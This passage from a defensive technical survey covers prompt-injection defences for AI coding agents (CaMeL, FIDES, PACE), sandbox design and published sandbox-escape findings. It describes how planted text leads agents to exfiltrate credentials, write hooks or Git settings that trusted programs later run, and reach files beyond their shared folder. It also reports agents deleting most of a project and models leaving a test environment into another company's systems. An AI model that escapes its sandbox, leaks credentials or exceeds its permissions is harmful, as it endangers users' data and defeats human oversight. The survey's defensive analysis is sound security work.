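These limits are hard to set because the developer has to choose them before knowing which files the fix needs. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies, some too strict and some too loose, contributed to 130 of their 290 reports of file misuse. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

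A rule can also block one way of doing something but leave another open. In 77 reports, the rules on built-in tools did not cover shell commands, for instance when an agent used the shell to display a file that the harness had stopped it from opening. In 52, a filter checked the wording of a command instead of its effect. Blocking the delete command `rm`, for example, does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that applies each rule to a path, whichever program tries to use it.

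Most such rules apply to each call separately. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that an agent could read a secret in one permitted step and send it away in another. To prevent that, the harness has to track where the data in a call came from.

### What people approve

When no rule covers an action, many harnesses prompt the user for approval, though how often they do so varies by product. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, the built-in tools of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot prompted the user by default before changing a project file, while those of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not.

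An agent that asks the user to approve every consequential action produces many prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on a simulated copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site. The agent needed about three approvals per task, even though the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post.

Users often learn little from permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and it included an option not to be asked about that editing command again. Users may learn just as little from a short command, such as the one that starts the shop's tests.

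User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision. People rarely report a prompt that worked, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often users approve without reading. But the reports show that approval fails in practice, and that more careful users could only partly fix the problem.

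One improvement is to ask the user to approve the effects of an agent's commands after they run, instead of approving each command beforehand. YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual 99% success rate. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Reviewing changes afterward can't undo a leak, so YoloFS still has to block sensitive reads or ask about them before they happen.

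Another option is to replace the person with a second model, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, and unlike a list of forbidden commands, a model can compare an action with the request. But it can be wrong, and Nasr and colleagues' success against classifiers is a reason to doubt that it would withstand a persistent attacker, although they didn't test auto mode.

Ordinary software can also determine which actions need a person's approval, if it tracks where data came from. The wording of an email cannot change the result of such a check. CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind.

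### CaMeL and a reminder to Bob

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this pattern and published CaMeL, which builds on it, in 2025 to close the gap.

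Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form looks like this:

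```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", message)
send(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `message`, without passing it to the privileged model. Next it gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter accepts the returned value only if it has the form of an email address, then stores it too.

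Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can't forward anything because it has no tools and the plan has no step for forwarding mail. The worst it can do is return the stranger's address as Bob's. Under the older two-model pattern, the reminder would then go to the stranger. That leak is minor, but it would be serious if the user had asked to send Bob a confidential document.

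CaMeL closes this gap by giving each value a label, which it calls a capability, that records the value's sources and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's untrusted label. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the call and its arguments against a policy. In Willison's example, the policy lets the message go to an address the user already trusts. If the address is unknown, the system asks the user one question about that specific recipient before sending the message.

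### What CaMeL guarantees

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, the tools behave as documented, someone has written correct labels and policies, and the interpreter works as designed. Under these assumptions, untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, introduce a tool that the plan doesn't use, or get a value past a policy that forbids it, even if neither model recognises the attack.

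The guarantee does not cover whether the quarantined model's answers are true. A hostile email could make the model return an empty summary or the address of the wrong colleague. If the policy allows reminders to any colleague, the reminder will go to that person.

Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. A plan may contain alternatives, such as clicking one button if a page shows a warning and another if it doesn't. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls an attack on this choice "branch steering". A fake button, for example, can lead the agent to take a dangerous branch that the plan allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes adding constraints to each branch, because a trusted plan alone doesn't prevent the attack.

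CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a program that sends an email only if a bank balance is high. CaMeL blocks the obvious version because the decision depends on a secret. But a program can also reveal the balance by skipping a line that would have changed a variable. CaMeL labels a variable only when a line changes it, so the skipped line leaves no label and the email goes out. An honest planner is unlikely to write such a program, so this gap probably matters more for the strength of the guarantee than for everyday attacks. Garby and colleagues add that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and they built an alternative with machine-checked security theorems.

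CaMeL also trusts the model that writes the plan. TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, treats that model as a possible attacker. The agent has to write its actions in the programming language Scala, and a compiler rejects any code that could pass classified data to a file or the network. Agents could write code that meets this requirement with no significant loss in performance. TACIT still allows harm within the agent's permissions, such as a bad edit to a file it is allowed to change.

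None of these checks would stop the malicious tool updates in Kan and colleagues' tests, because a tool's own code runs after the check on the call.

### Two alternatives: FIDES and PACE

A fixed plan is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the model choose one step at a time. Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names, but the model may open a variable and read it. If it does, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted from then on.

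Labels combine by simple rules. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, a label lists the permitted readers, and a value made from two documents keeps only the readers they share. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Di another, the readers of a summary of both are

$$\{Ann, Bob, Cy\} \cap \{Bob, Cy, Di\} = \{Bob, Cy\}$$

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted text played no part in choosing it. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An owner can require a tool's calls to satisfy both policies or at least one. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to an agent's shell, explains that when satisfying either is enough, data can reach someone who isn't allowed to read it, but only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send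 it.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The researchers chose this weaker guarantee because preventing every indirect leak would block too many ordinary actions.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning model read untrusted text and checks each tool call just before it runs. Software turns the user's request into a set of permissions limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry. Text from a web page or a tool can't add to these permissions. The software works out what each call would do and compares that with the permissions. A separate check traces whether secret or untrusted data could reach an unsafe action, and can block the call.

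Li and colleagues proved their main guarantees for a strict version of PACE but tested a looser one. The looser version can restore a call that the tracing check blocked, if the permissions allow it, and can repair a call without rechecking it. The main guarantees therefore don't fully apply to the test results below.

### Results on AgentDojo

Li and colleagues ran CaMeL and PACE on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective of three attacks, then the share of user tasks completed.

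| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% / 63% | 0.3% / 35% | 0% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 76% | 28% / 60% | 5% / 75% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% / 74% | 36% / 57% | 8% / 72% |

PACE looks better on both measures, but the attack rates for CaMeL are suspicious. CaMeL's planner never reads the attacker's text, so a change of model shouldn't raise the rate from 0.3% to 36%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded in another run of CaMeL on AgentDojo.

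The results for FIDES conflict in a similar way. On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Li and colleagues' most effective attacks on FIDES succeeded between 24% and 40% of the time, but Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES performs about as well there as their own system, which blocked every attack. Both conflicts may come from differences in the policies or in the software that connected each defence to the test. AgentDojo's scoring could also contribute, since Costa and colleagues found that it counted some blocked attacks as successes. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the table is weak evidence that PACE is more secure than CaMeL.

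The evidence that CaMeL reduces task completion is more consistent. In the *SecureClaw* run, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks with no attack present, while SecureClaw and a third defence, Progent, each completed 59. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

PACE is weakest against attacks that need only actions the user's request already permits. Li and colleagues examined all 629 combinations of user task and attack, and the permission check alone would reject the attacker's action in 375 of them. PACE's other checks would have to catch the remaining 40%. The researchers also used software to search for new attacks on 30 combinations. It succeeded in 21 without a defence and in none with PACE. But they chose all 30 from the cases where the permission check rejects the action, so the result doesn't show how well PACE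 handles the harder cases, where the action is permitted.

Costa and colleagues' results for FIDES come from an older model, GPT-4o, so they aren't directly comparable with the table above. After correcting AgentDojo's scoring, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. Without those checks, FIDES still hid untrusted text, but 21 attacks succeeded. The next table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present.

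| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In three of the four settings, hiding untrusted text allows some tasks that the policies would otherwise block. Travel is the exception because its tools mostly work in untrusted conversations, so FIDES adds complexity there without much benefit.

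There is less evidence on how much time these defenses add. Li and colleagues give no figures for PACE's overhead. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues' system took about as many turns as an undefended agent, though turns can vary in length and price.

### The tasks that strict separation blocks

These losses support the objection that people use agents precisely because the next step depends on what the agent reads. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES fails require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these actions by design, because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. The right actions depend on data in this way in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

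CaMeL fared worse on AgentDyn, which tests agents on shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two models and 4% with the third, while undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. Some researchers accept such losses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

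The bug fix is one of the difficult tasks. A planner that can't read issue 214 can't determine which file to open. If a FIDES agent opens the issue, its conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks the edit, test run and push the developer asked for.

Some failures have simpler remedies. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's results before it sees any, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds the format of the results to each tool's description, which needs to be done only once. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check a plan before any of it runs and tell the planner which rule the plan would break, so that the planner can write another. Better models also help, as FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

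When a task does depend on untrusted data, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer. The model might report only whether an email contains a meeting request. An instruction planted in the email can then change the answer but can't introduce a new command. The restriction weakens as answers accumulate, because ten yes-or-no answers can lead to up to 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) different outcomes. For issue 214, the quarantined model could choose one file from a list of the project's files. A hostile issue might then send the agent to the wrong file, but not to the developer's keys.

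PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, lets the user endorse a text once. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions. The shop's developer could endorse issue 214 in the same way, and a short bug report is easier to judge than a series of shell commands. The approval prompt would have to show everything the model will read, including text that GitHub hides on the page. A mistaken endorsement would be dangerous because the later actions would run without a prompt.

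They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair. Researchers had compared defended agents that received no human help with undefended agents that, in real use, would need a person to approve each consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks without needing approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for PRUDENTIA. When approvals were available, the ordinary agent and FIDES had similar completion rates, but the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals in total on the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. These counts assume that people judge every approval request correctly. Fatigue makes that doubtful, but it is also a good reason to prefer the system with fewer requests.

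In Li and colleagues' full results, an agent using PACE completed 61% to 74% of AgentDyn's tasks, within three percentage points of an undefended agent. On a smaller set of 60 AgentDyn tasks, however, PACE cut completion from 67% to 33%, so its effect on completion depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

In the shop's case, PACE could block a payment or a message to a stranger because neither is part of the request to fix issue 214. But it might allow a harmful edit to `ratings.py`, which could look like the work the developer wanted. The test program would then run the edited code with whatever access the operating system gives that program.

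## What sandboxes confine and where they fail

A permission rule applies to the command that starts the shop's tests, while a sandbox confines the test program, the edited `ratings.py` and any other program they start. The sandbox can limit the damage from a harmful edit that neither the model nor the permission rules stopped.

### Files, network and system functions

A sandbox sets three boundaries. The file boundary determines which files a program can read or change, and the network boundary determines which addresses it can contact. The third covers system functions, which are requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system), for instance to start another program, attach a disk or contact a background service on the same computer.

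A gap in one boundary can make the others ineffective. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that without network limits, a misled agent could send out any key it can read, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Access to system functions can also defeat file limits, because a program that can get a background service to open a file doesn't need access to the file itself.

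Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Approved connections pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each domain. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its boundaries need no approval. Those prompts had given weak protection, since users approved about 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

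Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter for planted instructions had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. A network rule would have blocked the transmission, and a file rule would have stopped Claude from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox generally allows reads, so a developer who wants to protect credentials with a file rule has to deny access to the folders that hold them.

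### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of operating-system rules. The program runs on the developer's machine, and the kernel blocks any request that the rules don't allow. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux for this. A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes but usually relies on the host's kernel. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with its own kernel, inside the real one.

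| | Operating-system rules | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | The kernel, background services and all files the rules allow | The kernel and any folders the owner connects | The software that runs the virtual machine, its simulated devices and any connected folders |
| Main cost | Little delay, but someone has to write detailed rules | A short start-up and a separate set of tools to maintain | A full start-up, more memory and less visibility from outside |
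| What a flaw can expose | Whatever the user's account can reach | The host, and often other containers on it | The host, if the flaw is in a shared part |

Some products add a layer that reduces what a container shares with its host. When Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers for claude.ai, the code runs in gVisor, which handles most of a container's system requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel.

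Using a virtual machine caused problems for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help with the error. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent executes. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, so the virtual machine doesn't confine those servers. Companies also complained that their security monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

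Virtual machines can also fail to confine a model. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model built for security work broke out of an ordinary virtual machine but not out of Firecracker, a minimal design that shares fewer features with its host.

### Rules that forbid and rules that permit

Whoever writes a sandbox's rules has to choose what happens to a request that no rule mentions. A deny list allows the request, and an allowlist refuses it. On macOS, the second line of a Seatbelt profile can settle the matter:

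```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/shop"))
```

This profile blocks everything except reading files in the `/shop` folder. The Chromium developers kerrnel and rsesek use a similar example to explain the format. With `(allow default)` instead, the program could do anything that a later line didn't forbid.

If an allowlist omits a permission that a program needs, the program breaks and a developer soon notices and adds it, but a gap in a deny list breaks nothing and may remain until an attacker finds it. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, from the company Pillar Security, explains that developers still choose deny lists because a program under an allowlist may hang for no visible reason, and finding the missing permission can take days (Lisichkin, 2026).

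An allowlist can also permit too much. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a sandbox whose list of allowed inputs was so broad that an attacker inside it could run code on the host as the current user. Docker has fixed the flaw.

### What the bug-fixing agent needs

To write an allowlist for the shop's agent, the developer can go through the bug fix and note what each step uses.

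| Step | Files | Network addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch issue 214 | None | GitHub, for reading issues |
| Install outside packages | Write to the package folder | The package registry |
| Edit the code | Write to `ratings.py` and its tests | None |
| Run the tests | Read the project, Python and the packages; write to a temporary folder | None |
| Propose the fix | Read the finished change | GitHub, for pushing one branch |

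The harness contacts the model's server from outside the shell sandbox, so the tests don't need access to that server. No step needs the developer's home folder, where the keys are. The step that runs the newly edited code needs no network access.

These needs change during the session, and some sandboxes let their owners change the restrictions to match. The cloud company Vercel rents out sandboxes based on small virtual machines. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), Brandon Tuttle of Vercel recommends allowing access to the package registry during setup and removing it before any generated code runs. According to Vercel's documentation, a Vercel sandbox starts with unrestricted access to the public internet, so the owner has to set these limits.

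A push to GitHub needs a credential, but the sandbox doesn't have to contain it. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks that a push goes to the configured branch and only then attaches the real GitHub token. Vercel's firewall can also add a credential to requests sent to one chosen destination. Code inside the sandbox can use the credential for these requests but can't copy it.

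The table lists two source files and two working folders as writable, while most coding agents are allowed to write almost anywhere in the project. A project folder also contains settings for Git, the code editor and the agent itself, and programs outside the sandbox read those settings.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

On 20 July 2026 Pillar published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), which describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent got around the sandbox by writing something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded, rather than by breaking the sandbox itself. Text planted in a project's documentation could lead the agent to do this during normal work.

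Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four types. The first is the incomplete deny list. Antigravity's Seatbelt profile allowed everything it didn't explicitly deny, and its deny list didn't cover every macOS feature that could start a program outside the sandbox. The finding applied only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and had let commands run without approval. Lisichkin recommends starting from a profile that denies everything.

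Project settings that act as code account for four of the seven. Cursor accepted hooks written in Claude Code's format and ran them outside the sandbox without asking the user, so an agent that could write a settings file in the project could choose a command for Cursor to run. To find out which versions of Python a project used, Cursor's Python extension ran programs stored in the project, which the agent could replace. Cursor protected Git's settings folder only under its usual name, but Git accepts other names. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task that the editor later ran. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) notes that Antigravity blocked a set of sensitive names in the editor's settings folder, so this was also an incomplete deny list.

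Anthropic had made a related mistake in Claude Code, which used to read a project's settings at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A stranger's hook could therefore run without the user's agreement. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes the settings.

Codex CLI trusted certain commands by name, letting them skip both the sandbox and the approval prompt because they supposedly only displayed information. One was a Git command with an option that writes to a file. An attacker could use that option to change Git's settings so that Git ran the attacker's code the next time the user compared two versions of a file. The reviewers who first handled Pillar's report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026)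 responds that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing in Codex would then have stopped the command.

The remaining type is a privileged service outside the sandbox. Docker Desktop, a common program for running containers, has a background service with access to the user's home folder. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all started from profiles that denied everything by default, but with certain settings their agents could still get this service to open files that the sandbox blocked. The attack worked only if Docker Desktop was on the machine and, in Cursor and Codex, if the agent had network access.

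| Product and weak point | Fix or response |
|---|---|
| Antigravity, sandbox profile | No patch reported |
| Antigravity, editor tasks | No patch reported |
| Cursor, hooks (CVE-2026-48124) | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor, Python programs (CVE-2026-73217) | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor, Git settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI, Git command | Fixed in 0.95.0; Codex now checks the command's arguments |
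| Cursor, Docker service (CVE-2026-73218) | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI, Docker service | OpenAI paid for the report but called it informational |
| Gemini CLI, Docker service | Google's team said its documentation already covered the risk |

### Checking Pillar's account

Pillar sells a product that records which programs read the files an agent has written and whether those programs then run something, so it benefits if buyers accept that sandboxing the agent is not enough. But most of its individual findings are supported by evidence beyond its own word.

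For Cursor, public records support three of the four findings. Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* reproduces the record for the hook flaw, which gives a severity of 8.5, and GCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* shows that the record cites Cursor's own advisory as confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* gives the same cause for the Python flaw as Pillar does. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) confirms the Docker flaw and lists GitHub's severity score of 7.7, but adds that the machine also needed a second tool, the Dev Containers CLI. In July, Pillar was still waiting for a CVE for the Git flaw. This finding is plausible because, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), Cursor had already fixed another flaw involving Git settings in version 2.5.

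The evidence for Codex is thinner. OpenAI assigned no CVE to the Git flaw. An entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, *WS-2026-0013* (2026), gives the same cause and fix as Pillar, but Mend.io updated it the day after Pillar published, so it may draw on Pillar's account. For Antigravity, the main evidence of Google's position is the replies Pillar quotes. In them, Google accepts both reports as valid vulnerabilities, though it lowered their rating because it considers them hard to exploit. The Next Web reports in *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* that Google patched neither.

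*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026), Pillar's detailed post, reports that only Cursor shipped a fix for the Docker finding. Pillar's summary misleadingly lists it as fixed in all three products, with a link to Cursor's advisory, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* repeats that the issue is resolved. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended but declined to assign a CVE because Codex now blocks services like Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow them. Someone who has allowed Docker in Codex, or who uses Docker alongside Gemini CLI, shouldn't assume that an update has fixed the problem.

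Many Cursor users were already safe when Pillar published, because Cursor 3.0 had come out more than three months earlier, on 2 April, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). The same release fixed two sandbox flaws that another company, Cato AI Labs, had found. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) explains that in one of them, the agent could choose a command's working folder, and the sandbox then allowed writes to that folder. Fogel describes the same mistake in an earlier version of Codex, where the model's output also helped determine the sandbox's boundary.

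Other records suggest that the problem goes beyond the tools Pillar tested. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a sandbox escape in Claude Code, in versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163, that also involved confusion over Git folders. Codex once trusted a search tool by name and approved it automatically even when the call included risky options, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025). In June 2026 researchers at Compass Security reported another Codex flaw, in the handling of arguments to Git commands. OpenAI has fixed it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). These cases make it credible that Pillar's four types are recurring mistakes, but none of them shows how often attackers exploit such flaws.

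### Leaks through approved addresses

A sandbox can successfully restrict access to files and system functions and still let data out through an address on its allowlist. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network rules allowed traffic to them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

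Anthropic concluded that allowlisting an address permits every function available there, including file uploads. It fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so the agent can no longer use an attacker's account. Anthropic also observed that the well-tested parts of its sandboxes had held, while the proxy it had written itself had failed. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reports that the company has patched a separate flaw in Claude Code's network proxy that could redirect traffic to unauthorised destinations.

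Vercel's firewall controls a sandbox's outgoing traffic from the host, outside the virtual machine, where code in the sandbox can't modify it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the name of the requested site, which is normally visible at the start, and checks it against the owner's list. It passes ordinary approved traffic without decrypting it. The firewall also filters DNS, the system that translates site names into numerical addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

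In October 2026 the security company AIR reported a way around this firewall. Servers use digital certificates to verify who is connecting, and checking a certificate can cause a server to contact another address. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that an agent could send an approved server a specially made certificate that caused the server to contact the attacker. Data could leave this way even though the sandbox never connected to an unapproved address.

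Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a patch and did not yet know what form it would take. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. AIR sells security products for AI agents, and Smalley's article contains no response from Vercel, so the technical account comes from one interested party. If the account is right, the flaw is harder to fix than the one in Cowork, because Vercel controls the traffic between the sandbox and the approved server but not what that server does next.

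The owner of a sandbox can still reduce the loss. A shorter allowlist leaves fewer servers an attacker could use as relays, and a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. The shop's source code would still be exposed because the agent has to read it, which is another reason to run the tests with no network access. GitLab (2026) advises companies to write allowlists that let agents reach as little as possible. It gave this advice after a July incident in which OpenAI's models left a test environment through a service they were permitted to use, then entered Hugging Face's systems.

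### Claude Cowork's shared folder

On 23 July 2026 the company Accomplish AI disclosed that the agent in Claude Cowork could reach files on a Mac outside the folder the user had shared with it. Cowork's local mode ran the agent's code in a Linux virtual machine and let the user choose which folder to share. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the virtual machine also had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to use. A flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent's ordinary account gain administrator rights. In Accomplish AI's demonstration, the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without any permission prompt. An attacker could have reached login keys and cloud credentials the same way.

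This finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Cowork's first version, in which the virtual machine has access to the chosen folder and a settings folder and "nothing else on the host is visible". A later change may explain the difference. The virtual machine's kernel became the only barrier between the agent and the user's other files. A virtual machine is supposed to protect its host even when an attacker takes over its kernel, but this one couldn't because it shared the host's files.

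Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls a partial mitigation. It protects people who accept the default, because the agent's code no longer runs on their Macs. People who choose local mode remain exposed unless they restrict the shared files and tighten other settings. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running local sessions. Updating the Linux kernel would close the route its researchers used, but the next kernel flaw of this kind could open the connection again. Removing the connection would protect users against the current flaw and later ones like it.

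### Files that trusted programs use later

In *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026), Eilon Cohen, the Pillar researcher who found the hook flaw, proposes that developers ask whether any program outside the sandbox will later trust and execute a file the agent has written. If so, the boundary has to cover that program too. Developers usually ask which files an agent may write, which he thinks misses the danger.

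The two main ways a toolmaker can do this are to stop the agent from writing such files without specific approval, or to run the programs that use them under the agent's own restrictions. For the Python flaw, Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* suggests either blocking changes to the files that make up a Python environment or turning off the editor's automatic search for Python. Blocking changes would interfere with ordinary work, because agents often need to set up a Python environment before they can run tests. It also depends on a list of dangerous files, which someone has to extend whenever a new editor feature reads a file not already on it. Running the editor's helpers inside the sandbox avoids the need for a list but may break helpers that need wider access.

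Running the agent on a separate machine still leaves a risk, because someone eventually has to copy its work back. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes CVE-2026-17106, a flaw in Docker's commands for copying files out of containers and out of Docker's own sandboxes. A malicious container could make the copying program create or overwrite files outside the folder the user chose. The program ran on the host with the user's rights, so the flaw could let an attacker run code there.

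For the bug fix, the shop's developer could give the agent a disposable copy of the project and take back only the text of the changes to `ratings.py` and its tests. Any hooks, Git settings or replaced Python programs would disappear with the copy. The developer should read the changes before opening them in an editor that runs project code, and should run the tests again inside a sandbox. The shop's live server will then run `ratings.py` outside the agent's sandbox, so any harmful line the developer misses would run with the server's rights, including access to customers' orders.

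## Finding flaws and reporting them

Specialists found most of the flaws described so far by studying one product closely. The IBM Research team, for example, exploited one weakness after another to get from a GitHub issue to a company's cloud storage. Experts can find problems that nobody has described before, but their time is expensive and they choose which products to test. Scanners and AI models can cover far more code. To judge them, a buyer needs to know what share of known flaws they find and how many false alarms they raise.

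### Scanning code with Agent Audit

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files without running the agent. The scanner marks where outside data enters a function, such as its parameters or a model's answer. It then follows the data through the function to check whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a shell command or a database query. The scanner gives each alarm a confidence score, which it lowers if the code cleans the data on the way. The score starts at 0.90 for a function that a model can call as a tool and at 0.55 for an ordinary function. The scanner also checks MCP settings for problems such as access to too many folders or missing authentication.

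Zhang and colleagues tested it on 22 samples in which experts had marked 42 flaws. Of the flaws, 19 involved injected commands or code, 9 involved MCP and other components, and 14 involved data and authentication. They also ran two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, for comparison.

| Scanner | Known flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 of 42 | 0 |
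| Bandit | 11 of 37 | 0 |

The published figures for Bandit account for only 37 of the 42 flaws, with no explanation for the other five. The test also favours Agent Audit, because the same researchers built the scanner and the test set. About a quarter of the flaws were in MCP settings, which the other two scanners treat as plain data.

Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so a project could run it on every change. Its main weakness is that it doesn't track data from one function to another. This matters because many of the flaws in earlier sections involved several parts of a product. For JavaScript and TypeScript, which several popular coding agents are written in, it only matches text patterns.

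### Attacking a running agent with AgentLens

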